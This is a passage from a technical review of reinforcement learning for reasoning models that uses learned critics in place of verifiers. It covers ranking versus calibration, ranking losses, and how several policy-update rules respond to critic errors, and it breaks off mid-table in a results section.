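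The critic's AUC of 0.746 on finished attempts shows that it hadn't memorized every answer. If it had, it could have compared the answer in each solution with the one it knew and gotten an AUC of 1. It may still have memorized some answers, since a critic that knew the answers to half the problems and guessed on the rest would average 0.75.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives some evidence from outside this training run that a critic can tell right attempts from wrong ones. It used a reward model to rank attempts at 83 coding problems and 27 maths problems. The model's top choice was several times more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

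### How much of the solution does the critic need?

Li and colleagues also truncated 1,024 solutions at various lengths and had the critic predict from each fragment whether the full solution would be correct. The solutions covered 128 problems, of which 46 had both correct and incorrect attempts.

| Tokens visible | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC | Share of score variation that lies between problems | Solutions already finished |
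|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% | 0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% | 14.1% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% | 39.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% | 76.2% |

At 256 tokens, the critic is almost exactly like the one in the example with two problems. Its scores reflect how hard each problem is but don't separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Its pooled AUC is still 0.958, which on its own makes 256 tokens look nearly as good as 5,120.

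Even a perfect critic might have a within-problem AUC near 0.5 after 256 tokens, because most attempts may still have about the same chance of success. By 4,096 tokens, the critic ranks attempts well, even when they haven't yet reached an answer. The within-problem AUC among those attempts was 0.844, though only 30 problems still had enough of them to compare.

Li and colleagues found that tightening the limit on how many tokens the policy could generate lowered the critic's precision, the share of attempts scoring above the threshold that were correct. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, 73.5 per cent of attempts finished and precision was 0.895. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 17.9 per cent finished and precision was 0.675. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.7 per cent finished and precision was 0.213. By contrast, precision was 0.879 when the policy wrote long solutions and the critic saw only the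 first 1,024 tokens.

The text given to the critic is much the same in both cases, because the policy has no information about the limit while it writes. But a fragment of a long solution counts as correct if the full solution was correct, while a solution that stops at 1,024 tokens usually has no answer and fails. The critic had learned to predict the outcome when the policy has room to continue. Its predictions may have been reasonable for that setting, but here the policy had to stop, and a policy trained on such scores got worse at competition problems.

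### Good ranking is not good calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.45 and no longer matches the success rate. In the example with two problems, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't rank the attempts within each problem.

A critic can get better at ranking attempts at the same problem while a fixed threshold on its scores gets worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. Between steps 200 and 300 of the run by Li and colleagues, within-problem AUC rose slightly, from 0.776 to 0.789, while the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect attempts rose from 0.46 to 1.08. They later used a threshold of 0.5215 with the frozen critic. Giving a reward of 1 to every score above it would have been right 80 per cent of the time with the step-200 critic but only 54 per cent of the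 time with the step-300 critic. They would have had to refit the threshold to avoid a much worse reward from the later critic.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found a similar separation between calibration and ranking in models that judge whether a coding agent has fixed a software fault. They varied the mix of successful and failed attempts in the training data. On attempts by the stronger of their two agents, the average gap between score and actual success rate was 0.121 with two successes per failure and 0.541 with eight failures per success. Yet AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and the share of faults fixed when the model chose the best of 32 attempts only from 71.0 to 70.6 per cent. A model that sees mostly failures presumably learns to score everything low, which worsens its calibration but barely changes how it ranks attempts.

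Shum and colleagues also compared two early models that were almost equally good at choosing the best attempt, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the models as rewards, one gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that gave steady improvement had an AUC 0.095 higher and about a third of the other's calibration error. Choosing a winner tests only the top of a ranking, while reinforcement learning also uses the scores of the other attempts. Because the models differed in both AUC and calibration, it is hard to say which mattered. The AUC is also pooled over all tasks, so some of the 0.095 may reflect better predictions of which tasks are hard.

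### Training on the order itself

If order is what matters, a critic could learn it directly. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) does this for the steps within a solution. The usual approach labels each step correct or incorrect and trains a network to predict each label separately. Li and Li instead start from the idea that, under an ideal policy, each correct step should raise the chance of success, the first mistake should lower it sharply, and further mistakes should lower it again.

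This gives an order for the Q-values of the steps, and the loss penalizes departures from it:

L = −(1/|C|) · Σₜ log [ exp(Qₜ) / (Σ_{q≤t} exp(Q_q) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ)) ]

Here |C| is the number of correct steps, t and q run over the correct steps in order, and w runs over the wrong ones. The sums over correct steps begin with Q₀, which stands for the bare problem and is fixed at 0. Each fraction compares a correct step with the correct steps before it and with all the wrong steps. The loss is small when each correct step scores well above the steps it is compared with. The margin ζ makes a small loss harder to reach by adding to the scores of the wrong steps. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores −3 counts as if it had scored 1, so training has to lower its score further.

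The loss does not rank the wrong steps against each other. The training data label every step after the first mistake as wrong, whether or not it is, and a version of the loss that also ranked the wrong steps did worse in most tests.

In one solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, the fourth step has a sign error. At that step, the estimate from the network trained on order fell from 0.482 to 0.004, while the estimate from a network trained on separate labels fell only from 0.848 to 0.628.

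To test the ranking of whole solutions, Li and Li scored each of 128 attempts per problem by its weakest step and picked the highest-scoring one. On competition problems, Llama 3 70B was right 37.4 per cent of the time without any selection. Using the network trained on separate labels to select answers raised this to 39.8 per cent, and using the one trained on order raised it to 51.4 per cent, the largest gain they found. On an easier set of problems, the three figures were 67.9, 70.8 and 72.3 per cent.

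The margin affected accuracy. In a separate comparison on the competition problems, accuracy was 46.6 per cent with no margin, 50.4 with ζ = 2 and 39.0 with ζ = 16. So the network needs to learn something about the size of the gaps as well as the order, but too much emphasis on the gap between right and wrong steps makes accuracy worse than having no margin.

This loss compares steps within one solution, not different solutions to the same problem, so any skill the critic gains at ranking attempts is a by-product. The critic is also not calibrated, because fixing Q₀ at 0 gives every problem a nominal 50 per cent chance of success at the start, however hard it is. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) treats this loss as one of three established options, alongside squared error and the usual loss for separate labels.

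### Trusting the critic one problem at a time

A critic may be reliable on some problems and not on others. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, September 2026) builds a training method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), around this possibility. The policy and critic are the same language model with different prompts. The critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has already solved the problem once, the critic also gets that solution to compare with.

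AC2 takes an earlier attempt, cuts it off at a random point and has the policy continue from there 16 times. What happens next depends on whether the critic is "ready" for that problem:

- If it isn't, all 16 continuations run to the end and get real rewards. The difference between the critic's estimate at the cut and the average reward shows how accurate the critic is on this problem.
- If it is, each continuation normally stops after 10,000 tokens and the critic scores it there. Its advantage is that score minus the average of the 16. A continuation that reaches its end sooner gets a real reward instead.

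A problem becomes ready when the critic's last recorded error on it is below 0.18, its average error on all recent problems is below 0.20, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. A quarter of ready problems still get full continuations and real rewards, as an audit.

Wen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. The "real" rewards were grades from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because no simple program can check a written proof. GRPO, which uses a real reward for every attempt, reached a best average score of 18.50 per cent. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps instead of 120 and went on to reach 20.57 per cent. It used 2.5 times less computation to generate text by the time it passed GRPO's best score, but that figure excludes the computation for running the critic and updating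 the weights. The two methods finished about level when scored on the best of 16 proofs.

The readiness check seems to be necessary. A variant that used the critic on every problem as soon as its average error was low enough scored 13.10 per cent at step 40, compared with 15.33 per cent for a similar run that kept the check. At that point, the critic was scoring only 18 per cent of problems in the run with the check. This comparison rests on a single pair of runs, which started from different checkpoints. With shorter continuations of 2,000 tokens, progress stopped earlier and the score later fell, which fits the older finding that critics struggle to compare short steps.

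However, the check compares the critic's estimate with the average reward for the problem, so it tests how well the critic estimates the problem's difficulty from that point, not whether it ranks right attempts above wrong ones. The critic that gave 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem would pass with an error of zero, but AC2 would learn nothing from that problem because all the advantages would be zero. A critic with the right average that scored wrong attempts above right ones would also pass, and it would train the policy to favor the wrong attempts.

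Wen and colleagues report a more direct test. At step 80, they let continuations run to the end and compared the critic's advantages with those from real rewards. The correlation was 0.388. About 30 per cent of the continuations had finished within 10,000 tokens, so both methods used the same real reward for them, which probably raises the figure. But a single outcome is partly luck, so even a perfect critic wouldn't reach 1. The critic's ranking seems to give some information about which continuation is better, but it is far from exact.

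AC2 also still needs real rewards on every problem that isn't ready, and about 30 per cent of sampled problems weren't ready by step 200. A variant without audits reached 18.66 per cent, slightly above GRPO, but it also used real rewards on problems that weren't ready. AC2 uses the critic on a problem only after the critic has been shown to be reliable there, so the method only works if training returns to the same problems several times.

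## How does a ranking of trajectories change the policy?

A score has no effect until an algorithm turns it into a change in the policy's weights. Most of the algorithms in use give each attempt yᵢ a number wᵢ and then move the weights θ a small distance α in this direction:

Δθ = α · Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of attempt i fastest. A positive wᵢ makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute wᵢ from the scores.

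Suppose the policy makes eight new attempts at the counting problem, and the critic scores them 0.91, 0.84, 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.15. The first, third and fourth are correct. The other five are wrong, including the second, which ends in 301. The critic's only mistake is the 0.84, which ranks a wrong attempt above two correct ones. Its AUC on this problem is 13/15, or 0.87, close to the 0.837 that Li and colleagues' frozen critic averaged.

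To calculate the gains and losses, suppose these eight attempts are the only texts the policy can write, each starts with a probability of 12.5 per cent, and training can adjust each one separately. Probabilities must sum to one, so a small step makes an attempt more likely only if its weight is above the average of the eight. An attempt with a positive weight can still lose probability to attempts with larger weights. A real policy can write vastly more than eight texts, so an attempt with any positive weight usually gains probability, mostly from unsampled texts. Attempts also share wording, so making one more likely tends to make similar ones more likely too.

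### Imitating the best attempt

The simplest rule is to train only on the top-ranked attempt, giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. If training continues until the policy fits this data perfectly, the policy will produce that attempt 100 per cent of the time and never produce the other seven, including the two other correct ones.

The critic's mistake does no harm here because the update uses only the top-ranked attempt. But that attempt scored only 0.07 higher than the wrong one. If the critic had given the wrong attempt 0.92, the whole update would have reinforced its answer, 301.

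Digi-Q, the phone agent of Bai and colleagues, learns this way. For each stored screen s, a policy that imitates the stored data proposes 16 commands, and the critic estimates Q for each. Training then maximizes

J = average over screens of Σᵢ δ(aᵢ) · log π(aᵢ | s)

where δ(aᵢ) is 1 if aᵢ has the highest Q of the 16 and Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s) is positive, and 0 otherwise. The second condition keeps the policy from imitating the best of a bad lot. In the counting example, V is about 0.50, the average score, so the first attempt has an advantage of +0.41 and passes. With 16 candidates and an accurate V, the condition should rarely make a difference. If each candidate has an even chance of beating the average, all 16 fall short on one screen in 65,536. It matters more when there are few candidates, or when the networks for Q and V disagree.

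One of two alternatives Bai and colleagues considered was REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which uses the advantage itself as the weight. Many weights are then negative, and a log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing an action's log-probability down indefinitely. When the policy generates its own training data, the pushing stops because the policy soon stops producing the action. With stored data, training continues to push down the same bad action, however rarely the policy would now choose it. Bai and colleagues call the method brittle on such data and say it needs careful tuning.

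The other alternative was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), in which every weight is an exponential of the advantage and therefore positive. This is stable, but it keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. Best-of-N imitation also limits how far the policy can move in one round. An answer can't win unless it is among the N samples, so its probability can grow at most N-fold, which still allows a large change when N is 16.

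With the same critic, REINFORCE agents completed 37.5 per cent of unseen shopping tasks, AWR agents 19.4 per cent, and agents trained with Digi-Q's best-of-16 update 58.0 per cent. The agent that collected the data completed 25.0 per cent. Bai and colleagues attribute AWR's poor result to its caution, but their measurements don't fit that explanation very well. The AWR policy ended at a KL divergence of 2.84 from the stored behaviour, nearly as far as the best-of-16 policy at 3.28, and it performed worse than the agent that collected the data. The number of candidates may explain more. AWR learned from the one command stored for each screen, while Digi-Q had 16 to choose from, and its results improved each time Bai and colleagues raised the number of candidates, from 1 to 4, 8 and 16.

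### Weighting every attempt

Training on all eight attempts, with more weight on the better ones, keeps the third and fourth in play. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, did this for simulated robots. At each state, the policy sampled several actions, a critic estimated Q for each, and the actions received new probabilities:

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / η)

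Ordinary supervised learning then fitted the policy to the reweighted actions. The method is derived by assuming that the robot succeeds and working out which actions it probably took. Many rival methods improved an action by following the slope of Q, for instance towards slightly more force at a joint. This has no direct counterpart in text, because an answer such as "400" can't be adjusted by a small continuous amount. The 2018 method uses Q only to compare samples, so it is fairly easy to apply to language models.

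The temperature η controls how much the size of the scores matters. If η is very large, all eight attempts keep about 12.5 per cent. At η = 0.05, the first attempt gets 80 per cent and the second nearly all the rest. As η approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N imitation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit how far q may move from the old policy and solve for the η that meets that limit.

A follow-up, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* by Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), treats the exponential as one of several options, since any function that preserves the order of the scores gives better actions more weight. One alternative weights each action only by its rank i among the N samples, in proportion to ln((N + 0.5)/i).

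The scores can also serve as weights directly. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, a method that alternates between training the policy on unlabelled problems and retraining the critic on labelled ones, derive this from Bayes' rule. If the critic's score is the probability that an attempt is correct, then the distribution of attempts given that they are correct is

q(y | x) ∝ V(x, y) · π(y | x)

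The eight scores add up to 4.00. Suppose they were accurate probabilities of correctness. If someone drew one of the eight attempts at random and learned only that it was correct, the chance that it was the first would be 0.91/4.00, or about 23 per cent.

The table shows each attempt's share, in per cent, once the policy has fully fitted the weighted data.

| Attempt | Score | Correct? | Best of eight | Score as weight | exp(score/0.2) | ln(8.5/rank) |
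|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | Yes | 100 | 22.8 | 43.7 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 0.84 | No | 0 | 21.0 | 30.8 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Yes | 0 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 0 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 0.40 | No | 0 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 0.33 | No | 0 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 0.20 | No | 0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.15 | No | 0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct attempts together | | | 100 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 60.4 |

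Every scheme raises the combined probability of the correct attempts above its initial 37.5 per cent, so each improves the policy despite the critic's mistake. Every scheme except best-of-eight also makes the wrong second attempt much more likely. With the exponential weights, its probability grows to 30.8 per cent. The correct third and fourth attempts become less likely, even though their scores are above average, because the exponential weights favour the highest scores so strongly.

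Even the mild schemes concentrate weight on the highest-scoring attempts when they are repeated. If the policy goes through ten rounds of weighting by score and the critic's scores stay the same, each attempt's weight is in effect proportional to its score to the tenth power. The first attempt then has 68 per cent of the weight, the second, which is wrong, has 30 per cent, and the other two correct attempts have 2 per cent between them.

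When a training batch contains many problems, exponential weighting favors attempts at the easy ones. With a temperature of 0.2, an attempt that scores 0.9 on an easy problem weighs about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.1 on a hard problem, even if both are typical for their problem. Unless the weights are made to sum to one within each problem, the policy learns mostly from problems it can already solve. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) deal with this by subtracting the state value V(s) from the reward R that the action led to. The weight is then exp((R − V(s))/β), where β is the temperature. They found this subtraction crucial.

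Their formula is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing the expected advantage while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the policy that collected the data. In practice the weights sometimes become very large, so Peng and colleagues cap them, which can erase part of the ranking. With β = 0.05 and V = 0.50, for example, the first two attempts have weights of about 3,640 and 898. A cap of 20 would reduce both weights to 20, so the wrong attempt would count as much as the best correct one.

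### Preferred and rejected pairs

None of the weights so far is negative, so bad attempts become less likely only because others gain. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pushes them down as well. It was designed for human preferences between two responses, but a critic's ranking can supply the pairs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, give the loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ as

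L = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a constant. The margin m measures how much training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Differentiating the loss gives the preferred response a weight of +β·σ(−m) and the rejected one a weight of −β·σ(−m). At the start m is 0, so the weights are +β/2 and −β/2 regardless of the critic's scores. Both weights shrink in magnitude as m grows.

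Eight attempts make 28 pairs. If training uses them all, the top-ranked attempt is preferred in all seven of its pairs, a net of +7. The second-ranked attempt, which is wrong, is preferred in six and rejected in one, a net of +5. The remaining attempts have +3, +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Multiplied by β/2, these net counts are the attempts' weights in the first training step, so the weights depend only on rank. Of the 28 pairs, 13 put a correct attempt above a wrong one, and two, both involving the second-ranked attempt, put a wrong attempt above a correct one. The other 13 compare attempts that are both right or both wrong, so they teach the policy distinctions that a verifier wouldn't make. Training only on the pair with the highest and lowest scores would avoid the two reversed pairs, but it would ignore the other six attempts.

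Two studies of agents build such pairs one action at a time. In *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a web-browsing agent explores different actions from the same page. Each action's score combines the average result of the searches that passed through it with a rating from a language model, and DPO then trains the agent on pairs of actions. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) take the preferred action from the best trajectory a search has found and the rejected one from the alternatives with the lowest estimated Q. They use DPO to train a separate model that scores actions, and leave the agent itself unchanged. They use pairs because a short search gives estimates of Q that are poor but still good enough to separate a good action from a bad one.

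*Direct Value Optimization* argues instead that pairs throw away useful information. Training on pairs treats scores of 0.91 and 0.15 the same as scores of 0.55 and 0.40, although the critic is far less sure about the second pair. Which argument is stronger depends on the critic. If its scores are close to true probabilities, the gaps between them are informative. Otherwise the gaps can mislead, while pairs depend only on the ranking, which hardly changed in the run by Li and colleagues when the scale of the critic's scores shifted.

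DPO's loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between their changes in log-probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 while that of the rejected response falls by 50. The margin is then 4 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, but the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which the critic has never scored. Zhang, Cui and colleagues saw this kind of decline in their DPO runs, where the margin kept growing while the preferred solutions lost probability relative to the reference policy.

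Their alternative drops the pairs and fits the policy to the values by squared error:

L = mean of ½ (β log [π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] − [r + V(s′) − V(s)])²

The term in square brackets at the end is the advantage of step a. A perfect fit changes the log-probability of each step by its advantage divided by β, which is the same solution exponential weighting is meant to reach. But this loss gives a bad step a specific target probability and stops lowering the step's probability once it reaches that target. The values can come from a fixed critic, though values from a tree search worked better.

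### Group-relative advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Its usual inputs are marks from a verifier, but critic scores fit the formula equally well:

Aᵢ = (scoreᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The eight scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. The advantages are +1.56, +1.29, +0.46, +0.19, −0.38, −0.65, −1.14 and −1.33, so training makes the first four attempts more likely and the last four less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

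The wrong second attempt gets +1.29, which is what each of the three correct attempts would have received with marks from a verifier. Each wrong attempt would have received −0.77. The critic's mistake also hurts the other attempts, because it raises the mean. The fourth attempt, which is correct, is only 0.05 above the mean and gets hardly any credit. If the critic had given the second attempt 0.10, the mean would have been about 0.41, and the fourth attempt would have been 0.14 above it.

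Subtracting the mean does less than it may seem to. Weighting by the raw scores pushes all eight attempts up, while group-relative weights push four of them down. But the mean is only a baseline, so in the simplified eight-text policy the first step is the same either way, apart from its size. (Because the mean includes the attempt's own score, it shrinks the average update slightly, by one part in eight here.)

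Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect when a critic supplies the scores. A verifier often gives every attempt in a group the same score, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update. A critic's scores almost never tie exactly. If all eight attempts are good and their scores range only from 0.90 to 0.92, the division scales up those small gaps, and the group affects the policy as strongly as one with real differences in quality.

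Li and colleagues tried group-relative advantages with their frozen critic and found a related problem. Their reward was the critic's score minus an adjustment for response length. Attempts in a group differ in length, so subtracting the group's mean does not remove the adjustment, and dividing by the standard deviation then increases its share of the advantage. The run reached its best average accuracy in 5.5 hours, while a run that used the critic as the baseline took 16.3 hours, but accuracy declined afterwards in both.

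### One critic as reward and baseline

A critic also scores unfinished text, which allows credit to vary within an attempt. *TEMPO* and RFPO, the method of Li and colleagues, both use this. *TEMPO* starts from the weighting by score described above. The attempts already come from the current policy, so the weighted objective is simply the average of V(x, y) · log π(y | x) over the samples. Zhang, Kong and colleagues then subtract the critic's value at each token as a baseline:

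Aₜ = V(finished text) − V(text before token t)

Both papers write the baseline as the value of the text up to and including token t. Taken literally, that would subtract the token's own contribution, so with an accurate critic every token's average advantage would be zero. Standard PPO software uses the value of the text before the token. Li and colleagues used a standard library, so the difference is probably only in notation.

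The formula gives each token the sum of all later changes in the critic's estimate. Suppose the first two attempts at the counting problem both start by subtracting the 499 even numbers and then the 199 multiples of 5. Suppose also that the critic's value is 0.50 at the start, 0.55 after the first subtraction and 0.60 after the second. Attempt 1 then adds back the multiples of 10, which raises the value to 0.88, and answers 400. Attempt 2 stops and answers 301.

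| Next step | Value before it | Attempt 1, final score 0.91 | Attempt 2, final score 0.84 | Attempt 2 if the final score were 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the even numbers | 0.50 | +0.41 | +0.34 | −0.49 |
| Subtract the multiples of 5 | 0.55 | +0.36 | +0.29 | −0.54 |
| Add back the multiples of 10 (attempt 1) or answer 301 (attempt 2) | 0.60 | +0.31 | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| Answer 400 (attempt 1) | 0.88 | +0.03 | | |

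With an accurate final score for attempt 2, the two attempts push the shared steps in opposite directions, and the pushes roughly cancel. Where the solutions diverge, training strongly favors adding back the multiples of 10 (advantage +0.31) over answering 301 (−0.59). The critic's mistake nearly removes that preference, because it gives both continuations a positive advantage, with a difference of only 0.07.

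The table also shows that a step earns little credit when the critic's estimate of success was already high. Writing "400" at the end of attempt 1 earns +0.03, whereas a group-relative advantage would give it the same +1.56 as every other token in the attempt.

Credit could be divided more finely by using the change in the critic's value across each step as that step's advantage. Adding back the multiples of 10 would then get +0.28, and the two subtractions +0.05 each. But this would rely on the critic's values throughout the solution, and early on they barely separate right attempts from wrong ones. Using the final score as the reward relies on the critic mainly at the end, where its ranking is better, and the earlier values affect only the baseline.

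Using one network for both terms also means that if the critic overrates every text about a certain problem by 0.2, the error cancels in the subtraction. Li and colleagues give up this benefit in their main runs because they convert the final score to a reward of 1 or 0 before subtracting the baseline. With their threshold of 0.5215 and no length adjustment, the first four attempts get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, so their advantages at the first token are +0.50 and −0.50. The second attempt is wrong but gets the full reward, which raises the advantage of its decision to answer 301 from +0.24 to +0.40. The conversion does help with the correct fourth attempt, which gets the full reward although it scored only 0.55.

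### When all eight attempts are wrong

If all eight attempts at a very hard problem fail, a verifier would give each a 0, and GRPO would make no update. Suppose instead that a critic rates all eight as bad and gives each a tenth of its earlier score, so the scores run from 0.091 down to 0.015. The average score is now 0.05, and so is the value before the first token. The order is unchanged, so the methods differ here only in how much they use the size of the scores.

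| Method | What it keeps from the scores | Pushes bad attempts down directly? | Effect on the wrong second attempt in the original group | Update when all eight are wrong and scores are a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | Which attempt is first | No | None while it stays second | Imitates the top attempt in full |
| Score as weight | Size | No | From 12.5% to 21.0% | Same proportions, a tenth of the total weight |
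| Exponential, temperature 0.2 | Differences in size | No | From 12.5% to 30.8% | Nearly even, from 15.2% down to 10.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | Order | Yes | Preferred in 6 of its 7 pairs | Same as before |
| Group-relative | Relative gaps within the group | Yes | +1.29 on every token | Same as before |
| Critic as reward and baseline | Differences in size | Yes | +0.34 at the first token | A tenth as large |
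| Same, with a reward of 1 or 0 | Side of the threshold | Yes | +0.50 at the first token | Pushes all eight down slightly |

Best-of-eight, DPO and group-relative advantages make the same update as they would if the group contained good attempts. Digi-Q's condition doesn't prevent this, because the top attempt still beats the average of 0.05. The methods that keep the absolute size of the differences make a much weaker update, which seems more sensible when the critic rates every attempt as a failure. Li and colleagues rescale their advantages afterwards, but over the whole batch, so this group's advantages stay small compared with those of other groups. A reward of 1 or 0 reinforces none of the eight attempts.

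Learning from failures could still be an advantage on hard problems, where verifiers provide no signal. An attempt with one slip near the end is a better example for the policy than one based on a misreading of the question, but a critic trained on final outcomes gets the same label, 0, for both. Within-problem AUC doesn't measure whether the critic ranks failed attempts sensibly, because it only compares correct attempts with incorrect ones.

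## How much does training on a critic improve reasoning?

On competition maths problems that the policy didn't train on, the gains so far range from slightly below zero to about five percentage points. They are much larger on phone tasks, where the starting agents were weak, and when the policy trains on the test questions without their answers.

### RFPO against PPO with labels

Li and colleagues tested one of their three RFPO policies after 300 steps of label-free training. It made 16 attempts at each problem in four sets. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, with 30 problems a year. AMC 2023 is an easier set of 40 problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, unlike anything in the policy's maths training. The main comparison was a PPO run that used a verifier and started from the same policy and critic. In another run, a random half of the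 attempts got a verifier's mark and the rest got the critic's reward. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct (pass@1).

| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| PPO, all labels | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| RFPO, half labels | 22.7 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
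| RFPO, no labels | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RFPO performs on par with PPO, but PPO gained only 1.8 points on average, so a policy that learned nothing would also have finished within two points of it. A single AIME problem that goes from never solved to always solved adds 0.8 points to the average across the four test sets, more than the 0.7-point gap between the methods. PPO's lead also depends on AMC 2023, where it gained 2.2 points and RFPO lost 1.4. On the other three sets, RFPO gained slightly more than PPO, averaging 1.9 points against 1.6.

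Both methods gained only 0.7 points on AIME 2026, less than the scores varied across repeated tests of nearly the same policy. Five other runs began from this starting policy, and their first scores on that set, with eight attempts per problem, ranged from 20.0 to 24.2 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested every policy on AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 every ten steps. Averaged over both sets and all tests up to step 300, PPO scored 48.3 per cent and the label-free runs scored between 47.2 and 47.4. The label-free scores are so close together that PPO's lead of about one point may well be real, but there was only one fully labelled run, so it is unknown how much PPO's result would vary. PPO also learned more on the training problems, raising the share of correct attempts from 52.2 to 55.8 per cent, while the label-free runs went from about 52 per cent to between 53 and 54.

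The gains are small largely because the starting model had already been improved by earlier training. The original base model averaged 16.4 per cent on the four sets (with a simpler prompt), imitating worked solutions raised this to 35.5, and 700 steps of PPO with a verifier raised it to 40.0. By then, even training on true labels could add little. A label-free run starting at 35.5 per cent would better test whether a critic can improve a model as much as a verifier can, because PPO with a verifier is known to gain at least 4.5 points from there.

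The results on repeated attempts are mixed. In the final test on AIME 2026, the PPO policy solved 50 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts and the RFPO policy solved 40 per cent, a difference of three problems. But over the last ten tests during training, RFPO had a higher estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, 37.2 per cent compared with 34.4 per cent for PPO. Two of the runs that used the critic's score without converting it to a reward of 1 or 0 peaked higher on AIME 2026 than any PPO or RFPO run and then fell.

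### Unfinished attempts and the cost of training

RFPO does better relative to PPO when many attempts run out of tokens before finishing. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 5,120, which cut off about half of the RFPO policy's attempts. On the same long-run average, RFPO scored 47.6 per cent and PPO scored 46.6 per cent.

The reversal may have happened because a verifier gives an unfinished attempt a 0 even if it was going well, which pushes the policy towards shorter solutions. A critic can reward the same attempt for being on the right track. RFPO's attempts kept their length during training, while PPO's became shorter. However, the starting policy had scored 47.4 per cent on the two sets, so under this limit RFPO improved little, if at all, and PPO got slightly worse. Each method had only one run at this limit.

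At the 4,096-token limit, 300 training steps took 264 GPU-hours with RFPO and 327 with PPO. At 5,120 tokens, they took 281 and 388, respectively. These figures exclude the critic's own training.

Nearly all of the time saved at 5,120 tokens comes from freezing the critic. Updating the critic took 151 of the 582 seconds in a typical PPO step, while a whole RFPO step took 421 seconds. Freezing the critic also freed 9.4 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. Removing the verifier saves almost no time, because comparing two answers is quick and the policy has to generate its attempts either way. PPO with a frozen critic as the baseline and a verifier as the reward should therefore take about as long per step as RFPO. GRPO with a verifier should be slightly faster because it doesn't run a critic. By the same timings, removing the critic's 37-second pass would shorten an RFPO step to about 384 seconds.

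Unlike a verifier, the critic can save the time spent waiting for attempts to finish. RFPO with the shorter limit used about a third less computation than PPO with the longer one and scored 0.7 points lower on the long-run average. That is a reasonable trade, and it should improve on tasks where attempts run much longer than a few thousand tokens, though Li and colleagues didn't test any such tasks.

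### Training on the test questions

Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains from TEMPO, which alternates between training the policy on unlabelled problems and retraining the critic on labelled ones. The unlabelled problems came from the benchmarks AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder Beyond AIME, so the policy saw these questions during training but not their answers. The researchers kept AIME 2026 and OlymMath, a set of olympiad-level problems, out of training. All three models had already been trained with PPO on labelled problems. The table shows accuracy before and after TEMPO, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

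| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Beyond AIME | AIME 2026 (held out) | OlymMath (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
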